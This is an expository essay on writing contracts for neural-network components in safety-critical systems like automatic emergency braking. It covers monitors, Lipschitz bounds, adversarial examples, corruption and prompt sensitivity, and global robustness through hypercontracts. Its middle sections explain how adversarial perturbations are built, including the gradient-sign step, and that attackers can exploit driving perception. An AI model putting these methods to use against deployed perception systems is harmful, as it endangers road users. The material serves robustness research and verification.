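# Contracts for neural-network components that are sensitive to small input changes

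## What a contract asks of a component and what a neural network offers

Design by contract is a way of building software in which each component has an explicit agreement that specifies what it may assume when other parts of the system use it and what it must deliver in return. If every component meets its agreement, engineers can reason about the whole system from the agreements alone. Okumus, Ramic and Kugele (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems*, trace the idea to Tony Hoare's 1969 work on proving programs correct, which describes a piece of code by a condition that holds before it runs and a condition that holds afterwards. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, turned the idea into a practical method. Engineers of aircraft and cars later extended the method to whole systems of sensors, software and machinery.

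Neural networks now do much of the perception in such systems, but they fit the method badly. The problem is easiest to see by comparing them with the kind of code Meyer devised the method for.

### Contracts between pieces of code

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains contracts with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, no more than 2 m in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side benefits from the other's obligations. The client gets a fast delivery, and the courier never has to deal with a parcel that is too heavy or unpaid.

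In a program, the client is the code that calls a routine and the supplier is the routine. A *precondition* is what the client must make true before the call. A *postcondition* is what the supplier must make true by the time it finishes. Meyer adds the *invariant*, a property that every object of a given type has from creation and that every routine open to clients must preserve. In a binary tree, for instance, the parent of a node's left or right child must be that node.

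Under this scheme, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. A routine doesn't have to meet its postcondition if its precondition fails, so Meyer advises programmers not to check the same condition in both the caller and the routine. Redundant checks add code, which creates more places for mistakes.

This works well as long as the caller can test the precondition and make it true. Meyer's main example is a routine that attaches a new node to a tree, on the precondition that the node exists, which one line of code can test. If a camera network's precondition is that there is no fog, the caller can't clear the fog, and no single line of code tests for it.

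### A camera, a brake controller and their contracts

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) wrote *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* with car and aircraft makers in mind. These companies buy whole subsystems from suppliers and discover errors late, when they put the parts together. The paper defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G about its behaviour. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) is a monograph on the theory. Other formalisms recast a specification as a game between a component and its surroundings, but according to *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021), engineers in industry find the explicit pair more natural.

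An example is a car with automatic emergency braking, in which a neural network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images. A brake controller in ordinary hand-written code reads the estimate and decides when to brake. To keep the example simple, the vehicle ahead is standing still.

| Component | Assumption (A) | Guarantee (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Daylight, dry road, vehicle 5 to 80 m ahead | Estimate within 2 m of the true distance |
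| Brake controller | Estimate within 2 m of the true distance, dry road, speed at most 15 m/s | Car stops with room to spare |

The definitions that follow are those of Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone. A run is the complete record of one drive: every image, every estimate, every true distance. Treat a component M as the set of runs it can produce, A as the set of runs in which the surroundings are as assumed, and G as the set of runs in which the component's behaviour is as required. Then M *satisfies* the contract if

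M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, if every run of the component that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Runs outside A do not count. A network that outputs random numbers at night can satisfy the contract in the table perfectly well, because that contract covers only daylight driving on a dry road with a vehicle in range. Fog by day is a different matter: nothing in the assumption excludes it, so a network that outputs random numbers there breaks the contract.

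*Refinement* lets an engineer swap one component for another. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. (Strictly, each guarantee is first extended to include all runs outside its assumption, but this doesn't change which components satisfy the contract.) A new network that is accurate to 1 m and also works at dusk can replace the old one without anyone rechecking the brakes. A network that is accurate to 1 m but only out to 60 m cannot, however much better it is on average. Meyer has the same rule for a routine that takes over another routine's work. The new routine may weaken the precondition or strengthen the postcondition, but it may not strengthen the precondition or weaken the postcondition.

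*Composition* joins two contracts into one for the combined system. The joint guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂, and the joint assumption is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). Consider a drive at 15 m/s in daylight on a dry road, with the vehicle in range. If the estimate stays within 2 m of the truth, the drive meets both components' assumptions and lies in A₁ ∩ A₂. If the estimate strays further, the drive breaks the network's guarantee and lies in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), a set of runs that two components satisfying their contracts cannot produce. Either way, the drive falls within the joint assumption. The outside world therefore no longer has to ensure the error bound, because the network's guarantee discharges the controller's assumption. It must still provide daylight, a dry road and a speed within the limit, since neither component guarantees them.

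Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and its brakes slow it by 6 m/s every second. It needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop. Suppose also that the controller brakes fully once the estimate falls to 30 m. The estimate is at most 2 m too long, so braking begins with at least 28 m of road left. The car therefore stops safely with more than 9 m to spare, or slightly less if we include the delay between camera frames.

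In fog, the network might place the vehicle 12 m further away than it is. The car then starts braking at 18 m, slightly too late, and hits the vehicle at about 3 m/s. With a 20 m error, it hits at about 10 m/s. If the network does not detect the vehicle, the controller never brakes. Such errors are plausible. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a camera-based cruise control and report larger errors in rain and fog, including a scene in which the software did not detect the vehicle ahead.

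In each of these crashes the brake controller satisfied its contract, because the contract's assumption failed. The proof also stops applying before the error is large enough to cause a crash. An error of 5 m would still leave about 6 m of road, but an engineer could not learn that from the two contracts, which do not cover errors above 2 m.

The components in the example also rely on each other. The network assumes that the vehicle is at least 5 m away, but whether the gap stays above 5 m depends on the brakes. The contracts therefore allow both components to fail together without either one breaking its contract. The gap closes to 3 m, so the estimate goes wrong and the controller brakes too late, which is why the gap closed to 3 m. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) call this circularity in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary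 Partitions*. They prove, for networks of interacting controllers, that local contracts together guarantee the global requirement exactly when each part's required behaviour lies within what its neighbours assume about it and the assumptions that a neighbour could violate form no cycle.

One known way to break such a cycle is to reason step by step in time and require each component to keep its guarantee one step longer than its assumption has held. This requirement is stronger than plain satisfaction. The drive begins with the vehicle 80 m away, so the current estimate is good. The braking decision is therefore good, and the gap is still above 5 m at the next frame. The same reasoning repeats at each frame until the car stands still.

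### How far the method has reached learned components

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a very similar braking system. The system has a radar with a manufacturer's guarantee for vehicles above a certain width, a laser with a guarantee in air free of rain and snow, and a learned camera system with no guarantee. The perception component outputs the median of the three readings. When the radar and laser readings are both within the error bound, the median is too, whatever the camera reading, so a proof covers those conditions and only the rest need simulated test drives. Combined with the proof, 15 minutes of simulation gave a stronger bound on the probability of keeping a safe distance than 8 hours of testing the system as a single block.

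That makes a good case for composition but a weaker one for contracts on neural networks, because the proof used nothing from the camera, and the simulation replaced the camera's output with the true distance plus a little random noise.

Work on learned components seems to have started late. Okumus and colleagues analysed 288 studies of contract-based design and found only two that applied contracts to such components, though their search dates from July 2023 and misses later work. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a safety contract for each machine-learning component in each driving situation. In principle, a perception component's guarantees can then serve as evidence for the assumptions of downstream components, as in the camera-and-brake example. The paper evaluates only single components and leaves composed contracts to future work.

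### What training produces

A programmer who writes the brake controller chooses its rule, such as braking below 30 m. A reviewer can find that line of code, ask why the number is 30, and trace what happens at 29 and at 31. The camera network has no such line. Its developers choose an architecture, which fixes the number of adjustable values (parameters) and how they connect. They then collect images labelled with the true distance and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters, often millions of them, until the outputs on those images are close to the labels. The developers set up the training, but *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) says they have only limited influence on how the resulting system solves the problem. On images outside the training set, the network outputs whatever its parameters produce. Retraining can change all of these outputs at once, so earlier analyses may no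 longer hold.

It is hard to write and prove a contract for a neural network because the network lacks a full specification, is opaque, and is sensitive to small changes in its input.

One sentence can completely specify a routine that sorts a list, but nobody has a complete specification of "the vehicle ahead" in terms of pixels. It would have to settle whether a trailer counts, or a motorcycle half hidden by a van, or a photograph of a car on the back of a lorry. The labelled images settle such questions only for the cases they contain. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers typically train networks from labelled data without any formal requirements. The 2 m bound in the table is a usable guarantee, but no one has written down what "vehicle" means in it, or what "daylight" means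 in the assumption.

People who call a network a black box usually mean that it is opaque, but the phrase has two senses. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that is proprietary. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction, between internals that the observer knows but cannot understand and internals that the observer does not know. A system can be a black box in one sense but not the other. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a tool that courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend is a black box because it is secret, although its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex.

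In either case the engineer has a *black-box component*, one known only by its inputs and outputs. If the cause is secrecy, the supplier can fix it by handing over the files. That may not be enough for a large network, whose files are millions of numbers. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how their network learns.

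A contract can still be meaningful for an opaque component, because it concerns only the component's inputs and outputs. Opacity does prevent engineers from proving that the component meets its contract in the usual way, by reading the code and reasoning from it. Some philosophers hold that one can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings, and a long record of accurate estimates is some evidence of reliability. But that record covers only particular conditions, and it is a poor guide to how the component will behave in new ones, such as fog.

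Neural networks can also be so sensitive that a change to an image that a person would barely notice turns a correct output into a wrong one. Engineers normally assume that a component that works at one setting will also work at a very close one, but they cannot rely on this with a neural network. This sensitivity causes accidental failures, and attackers can exploit it, as *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes for driving systems.

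### Monitors

When engineers cannot prove that a component meets its contract, they can still use a *monitor*, a program that observes the component's inputs, outputs or internal values during operation and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The system can then switch to a *fallback*, a simpler and trusted behaviour such as slowing down and handing control to the driver.

Design by contract included monitoring from early on, but in a minor role. Eiffel programmers can have the computer check preconditions and postconditions as the program runs. Meyer saw this mainly as a debugging aid, because he took every violation as a sign of a mistake in the software that someone should find and fix. Fog can violate the camera network's contract without any mistake in the software, so the network's monitor has to stay on for as long as the car is in use.

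Păsăreanu and colleagues base their safety argument for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway on two premises. The first is that the controller and the aircraft's motion are safe if the perception network's outputs meet a certain condition, and the second is that the outputs do meet it. Standard tools can check the first premise. Proving the second is infeasible, they write, because the network is complex and the camera and its surroundings are hard to model, so they propose checking the condition during operation instead.

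The car has no access to the true distance, which is why it needs the camera network. A monitor therefore cannot compare each estimate with the true distance and sound an alarm when they differ by 2 m. Miao and colleagues encounter this problem with their cruise control. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as an image unlike those in the training set, an estimate that jumps by 30 m between two frames, or a radar reading that disagrees with the estimate. Any of these signs can be absent when the estimate is badly wrong or appear when it is fine.

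## How a small input change produces a large output change

A change too faint for a person to see can disrupt a camera network as badly as fog can, even though fog alters the image far more. An image contains a very large number of values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the network's output.

### Adding up tiny changes

A simple example is a linear classifier that detects vehicles in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so an image has 150,528 values. The classifier multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A positive total, or score, means "vehicle" and a negative one means "no vehicle". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a car scores 3.

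Now move every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. To lower the score as much as possible, reduce every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each move lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but all of them push the same way, and the total falls by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

The score drops from 3 to −2.9, and the classifier no longer reports a vehicle.

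Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. About half of the moves then raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. What remains grows only with the square root of the number of values, and its typical size is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned change is 388 times as effective as a random change of the same size. This ratio is the square root of the number of values in the image, so it grows with image resolution. For an image with 12 million values, it would be about 3,500.

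Random testing rarely finds the harmful direction. A tester who tried a million random changes would probably never see the score move by more than 0.08, and might conclude that the classifier is very stable. A vast number of patterns are harmful, since moving about 75% of the values the wrong way is enough to lower the score from 3 to 0. But a random change moves each of the 150,528 values the wrong way with probability one half, so the share moved the wrong way is almost always within half a percentage point of 50%. The chance of it reaching 75% is less than one in 10^8,000. An attacker who knows the weights can find the direction from their signs.

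### Why a bound for the whole network is usually too loose

A deep network stacks many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear step between them. An engineer who wants to guarantee its behaviour would like a limit on how much it can magnify a change. The *Lipschitz constant* is that limit. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where f is the network and the double bars stand for ordinary distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The linear classifier has L = 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.88. Moving every value by 1/255 is a change of length 1.52, and 3.88 × 1.52 gives 5.9 again, so here the bound matches the worst case exactly.

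The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is very hard to compute, so the easy substitute is to find a bound for each layer and multiply the bounds. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) gives the layer bounds for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The bounds for its eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000.

Suppose the camera network from the braking example had the same bound, with its output in metres. The bound would guarantee that the estimate moves by less than 2 m only if the image changes by less than 0.0000025. Moving one colour value by a single step changes the image by 0.0039, about 1,500 times too much, so the guarantee would cover no image that a file can store except the original.

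The product is so large because it applies every layer's largest magnification to the same change. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer can magnify a change tenfold, so the product is 100, but together they return both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1. As Szegedy and colleagues point out, a small bound rules out harmful changes, but a large one does not show that any exist. Tighter bounds are possible but take much more computation.

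### Changes chosen by an attacker

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an input that makes a network output a chosen wrong label. The altered photographs they display are hard to tell from the originals, but AlexNet classified every one as an ostrich. The average change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two steps of 1/255. They called such inputs *adversarial examples*.

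Tests on handwritten digits show the same gap between chosen and random changes as the linear arithmetic. A network still classified about half the digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error would change with each input value, and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error:

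x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x).

This is the linear attack from above, with the gradient in place of the weights. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (A quarter of the full range is a large step, but digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.)

Goodfellow and colleagues then included such examples in the training data, a method called *adversarial training*. This method, combined with a larger network, reduced the error rate on altered images to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, so random noise is as ineffective for training a network to handle changes in the harmful direction as it is for finding that direction in testing.

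Adversarial training has improved a great deal since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε. Its main test, AutoAttack, combines four attack methods. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed the leaderboard as of mid-2026, when the newest network on it dated from 2024.

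| Test images and network | ε | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best robust network | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best robust network | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best robust network | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An attacker can still turn about a fifth of the best CIFAR-10 network's correct answers into wrong ones. Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when testers added attacks built on a related network. The top ImageNet network belongs to a family that lost two or three points on the CIFAR leaderboards in the same way.

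The leaderboard may understate what training at scale can do. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating earlier ImageNet records by 11.4 points with a very large network and web-scale data. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by an average of 8.5 points in Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary ImageNet networks with the same architecture.

### Competing explanations

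When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the gradient direction, the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, which suggests that adversarial examples lie in broad regions. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that they lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, too improbable to turn up in a test set. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, a result of designers choosing nearly linear parts to make training easier.

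The best evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is that different networks tend to make the same mistakes. In the paper, a simple linear classifier was tested on adversarial examples generated on a deep network. When both were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A much less linear network, which responds strongly only near stored patterns, did so 54.3% of the time.

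Linearity explains how tiny input changes add up, but it is less clear why training produces weights that make a network so sensitive to them. Adversarial training makes networks much more robust without changing their components. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks can represent functions that resist small changes, but say that ordinary training never requires them to learn one.

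In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are sensitive to small changes because they rely on faint patterns in images that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. Training only for accuracy favours the use of these patterns. To test this, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class the network had given it, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked like nonsense to a person, but the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the faint alterations must have carried real information about the classes. This also helps to explain why networks share mistakes, since those trained on similar data would pick up similar patterns.

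Adversarial training is meant to make networks ignore fragile patterns, but networks trained this way still classify some images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used 1,008 computer-generated images, each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the images matched people about half the time on their own disagreements, but this is uninformative because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers must match each person's choice. The other networks' lower agreement with people suggests that either fragile patterns survive adversarial training or networks differ from people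 in other ways too.

A third explanation is that the input has many dimensions, which would apply to any classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each value. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of a misclassified one. In an image with 150,528 values, the noise moves each copy about 388σ from the original, so the nearest error is very close by comparison. Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million only increases the 2.33σ distance to 4.75σ.

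In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on millions of random test points, but a deliberate search found points on the spheres that it misclassified. It is less certain how much this explains about photographs, which fill a far more irregular region than a sphere.

These explanations are mostly compatible. The linear explanation has the most direct support as an account of how networks magnify small input changes. The experiment with wrong labels is the best evidence about why training produces networks that do this. The geometric explanation implies that a very low error rate on random tests may not help much.

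### Light, blur and a shift of a few pixels

Rain and camera shake can cause large output changes even though they aren't chosen to exploit a network's weak points, as the change in the linear example was. Unlike random noise, they change many pixel values in a coordinated way, often by far more than 1/255. When a camera moves sideways by two pixels, some pixels along every sharp edge in the image change from dark to bright. The picture looks the same to a person, even though its pixel values have changed a lot.

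In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern for measuring such effects by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of strength. Recent tests on the same pattern show that the effect depends heavily on the kind of corruption. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images. Three detectors found at most 11% fewer people in rain than in clear images, but found nobody in low light. In *COD10K-C* (2026), which concerns camouflaged objects, simulated fog lowered the scores of four networks by only about 3%, while motion blur lowered the scores of two of them by a quarter. The small loss in fog is weak evidence that the camera network in the braking example would cope with fog, because Miao and colleagues saw larger errors in those conditions. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues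 (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, conclude more generally that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to another.

Average accuracy tends to decline smoothly as a corruption gets stronger, as *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found for four object detectors and most types of corruption. Individual answers can change abruptly. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked vision-language models the same question about 27 slightly altered versions of each image. In one case, a model correctly answered yes to a question about two monarch butterflies, but answered no when the image was shifted two pixels to the left.

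One study shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels. GPT-4o's answer changed for 8% of the shifted copies, and 19% of the images had at least one shift that changed the answer. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. Both models are now old, and the study tested them on only 560 images.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result for a small model from the newer Qwen3-VL family. In four runs on about 14,000 images, shifts changed the answer for 6.2% of the shifted copies and 16.8% of the images. The larger models in the study were more accurate but no more stable.

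A tester who tries one shifted copy of each image would therefore miss well over half of the images whose answers some shift can change. Average accuracy is even less useful for detecting this sensitivity. In the Qwen3-VL test, shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so most of the changes cancel out in the average.

### Rewording a prompt

The smallest edit to a language model's prompt is a different character or an extra space. Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel's value by 1/255. The model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, and even a trivial edit can change those numbers considerably.

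The founding measurement, FormatSpread (Sclar and colleagues, 2024), varied only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts. It found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). The same paper describes a study of 6.5 million test instances in which paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best. Stronger models seem less sensitive to format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive than GPT-3.5 but was still affected.

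Rosenfeld and colleagues also measured the effect of rewording the questions. They had a language model rephrase each question without changing its meaning, then gave the versions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with random sampling turned off, so that any difference in the answers came from the wording. On a benchmark of 7,600 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer across all rewordings for more than 60% of the questions. It gave the same answer across both the rewordings and the image changes for only about half.

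Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the linear idea to language models. They approximate the change in the log probability of the next word by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two prompts' internal values, which gives an approximate limit:

change in log probability ≤ size of the gradient × distance between the internal values.

An image classifier tends to bring images of the same class closer together as they pass through most of its layers. Liu and Chu found the opposite for prompts with the same meaning. In the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the distance between them grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The limit therefore stays too high to ensure that two wordings get the same answer, though, as with the AlexNet bound, a high limit doesn't mean the answers will differ. When they forced the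 distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive, but this would probably help whatever the original cause was.

Repeating a prompt does not show how sensitive a model is to the prompt's wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked language models to pick out the most important genes from a table of experimental results. Two similar wordings produced different lists, even when each wording gave nearly the same list every time. The wordings differed slightly in emphasis, which may account for some of the difference between the lists.

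### What one test shows about a contract

If the camera network's estimate is 1 m off on one image, the network has met its 2 m guarantee on that image. About 10^71,820 images differ from that one by at most one step in each value, and without a useful bound on L, we can infer little from the test about any of them.

Testing more of the neighbours helps with some kinds of change. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe an industrial procedure that sets a maximum tolerable deviation for a given strength of perturbation. Engineers apply blur, noise or a known attack to a set of test images and check whether the outputs stay within the limit. This is a sensible way to find out how a vibrating camera typically affects a network's outputs. However, the test covers only the perturbations that the engineers tried, while a contract's guarantee must hold for every run within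 the assumption. The 2 m guarantee also applies to each image separately, so an engineer who wants nearly identical images to get nearly identical estimates has to write that requirement into the contract.

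## Stating the guarantee when it compares two inputs

A requirement that nearly identical images get nearly identical estimates is unusual because an engineer can state it without knowing the right estimate for either image. This makes the requirement attractive for perception tasks, where nobody can define the right answer in terms of pixels.

### What an engineer can specify

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. Labelled data usually take the specification's place. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) write in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that engineers commonly treat the labelled images as the specification and the network as its implementation.

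Labels give the correct output only for the inputs that have been labeled, so one could conclude that a perception network cannot have a true contract. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, since checking a large system part by part normally requires a specification for each part. In earlier work, some of them derived constraints on the network's inputs from a requirement on the whole vehicle. They describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for failures and say the constraints are not a specification.

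The usual reply is that a contract can be partial, because engineers can state some properties exactly without defining "pedestrian" or "car". For example, a car detector should give the same answer when the car in the image moves or changes size. A network that approves loans should not reject an applicant if it accepts someone with a lower income who is otherwise identical. A small change to the input should not change the output much, a property called robustness.

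The reply is right, but these properties are weak on their own. A detector that outputs "no car" for every image satisfies the first and the third, and a network that rejects every loan satisfies the second. Robustness becomes useful when combined with evidence of accuracy. Suppose a test shows that the camera network's estimate for one image is within 1.5 m of the true distance, and an engineer has proved that changing each pixel value by at most one step moves this estimate by at most 0.5 m. Then the estimate stays within 2 m of the truth for all roughly 10^71,820 neighbouring images, provided the vehicle's true distance is the same.

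### Local and global robustness

The general form of a robustness requirement is

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ,

where f is the network, ε is the largest input change that the requirement covers, and δ is the largest output change that the engineer will tolerate. The letter d stands for a distance, which need not be the same for inputs and outputs. For a classifier, the second half usually becomes "x and x′ get the same label".

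*Local robustness* fixes x, such as one photograph from the test set, and lets x′ be any input within ε of it. *Global robustness* lets both inputs vary. A network with Lipschitz constant L is globally robust for every ε, with δ = L × ε, if the same kind of distance is used throughout.

Engineers verify local robustness more often because it is easier to specify, according to ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods for neural networks. In its example, a network must still label a photograph of a car "car" when the photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees. Such a guarantee does not extend to other photographs. A car's camera will almost never record an image from the test set on the road, so a local guarantee covers very little of what the camera will record.

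A global guarantee would cover every image the camera records, but it would ensure only that similar images get similar estimates, all of which could be wrong. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, argue that control systems often need this kind of consistency. Their example is a cruise-control network, whose actions should not differ drastically between similar situations. According to the ISO/IEC standard, global properties are easier to specify when each input has its own meaning. For example, engineers can state the valid range of each input to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but it is much harder to specify which combinations of pixel values are valid.

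### Why global robustness needs two runs

The two forms are easiest to compare if a run is one image together with the network's output for it, and a component M is the set of its runs. A *trace property* is a set P of acceptable runs, and M satisfies it if M ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* is a set H of acceptable components, and M satisfies it if M ∈ H. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" in 2008. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) lists robustness among the requirements that cannot be judged from individual runs.

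Local robustness around a fixed image with a known label is a trace property, so an engineer can check each run without looking at any other. If the label is "car", a run is acceptable when its output is "car" or its input is more than ε from the fixed image.

This works only because the label is known. If the requirement is only that all images near the fixed one get the same label, whatever it is, a run that outputs "car" and a run that outputs "van" could each be acceptable alone, but together they break the requirement. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines the two requirements separately and shows that one can settle the version without a known label by checking each possible label in turn.

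Global robustness does not use a fixed reference image with a known label. Suppose two images differ by one step in one pixel value, the vehicle is 41.5 m away in both, and the network's estimates are 40 m and 43 m. Both estimates are within 2 m of the truth, so both runs satisfy the camera network's contract. But the estimates differ by 3 m, which violates a robustness requirement with δ = 0.5 m.

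No choice of the guarantee G can fix this. Suppose G contained all the runs of every globally robust network. A network that outputs 40 m for every image is robust, and so is one that outputs 43 m for every image, so G contains all the runs of both. A third network that outputs 40 m for one image and 43 m for all others is not robust, but G contains all of its runs too, because each is also a run of one of the first two networks. Adding an assumption A doesn't help, because M ∩ A ⊆ G is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, which still checks single runs.

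If a run is a whole drive, as in the braking example, a standard contract can also forbid the estimate from jumping between similar frames. Both frames are in the record, so a monitor can check this during the drive. But the record contains only one image for each moment, so it does not show what the network would have output if an attacker had altered that image.

### Contracts built on sets of components

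Incer and colleagues developed *hypercontracts* to express requirements that compare runs. A hypercontract is a pair of sets of components. The first set contains the surroundings in which the component must work, and the second contains the acceptable complete systems. A component fulfils the hypercontract if combining it with any member of the first set gives a member of the second. The set of acceptable systems can include the network that always outputs 40 m and the network that always outputs 43 m, but exclude the one that sometimes outputs 40 m and sometimes 43 m.

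The paper's example is a digital system with a public input and a secret input, where a user without privileges must not be able to learn the secret from the output. If each input is one bit, requiring the output to equal the public bit is not enough to keep the secret. A component whose only runs have equal public and secret bits satisfies this rule, but anyone who reads its output also learns the secret bit.

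The correct requirement is that if the unprivileged parts of the system's memory match at the start of two runs, they must also match at the end. Global robustness has the same form, with "are close" in place of "match". Removing runs from a robust component cannot make it fragile, because fewer pairs remain to compare. The paper offers finite descriptions for hypercontracts with this property.

Hypercontracts can express global robustness, and they have their own rules for refinement and composition. They do not provide a way to show that a particular trained network is robust.

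### Checking two copies side by side

A common workaround is to treat two copies of the network as one larger network that takes a pair of inputs (x, x′) and produces the pair of outputs (f(x), f(x′)). One run of the larger network contains everything that global robustness compares, so global robustness becomes a trace property, which existing verification tools can check.

The idea comes from the verification of ordinary programs. *CertiFair* (2022) applies it to fairness, which also requires comparing two inputs, such as two applicants who differ only in gender. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) adds small auxiliary networks that describe which inputs to compare and which outputs to allow, so the same tools can handle several kinds of global requirement.

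The double network has twice as many inputs and neurons, and a tool that analyses the copies separately gives very loose bounds. If it establishes only that each estimate lies between 5 and 80 m, it can't rule out a difference of 75 m. Fukuda and colleagues therefore bound the difference between each neuron and its copy, starting from at most ε at the input and working through the layers. If the resulting bound is too loose, their tool picks a neuron, analyses positive and negative differences there as separate cases, and recomputes the bound.

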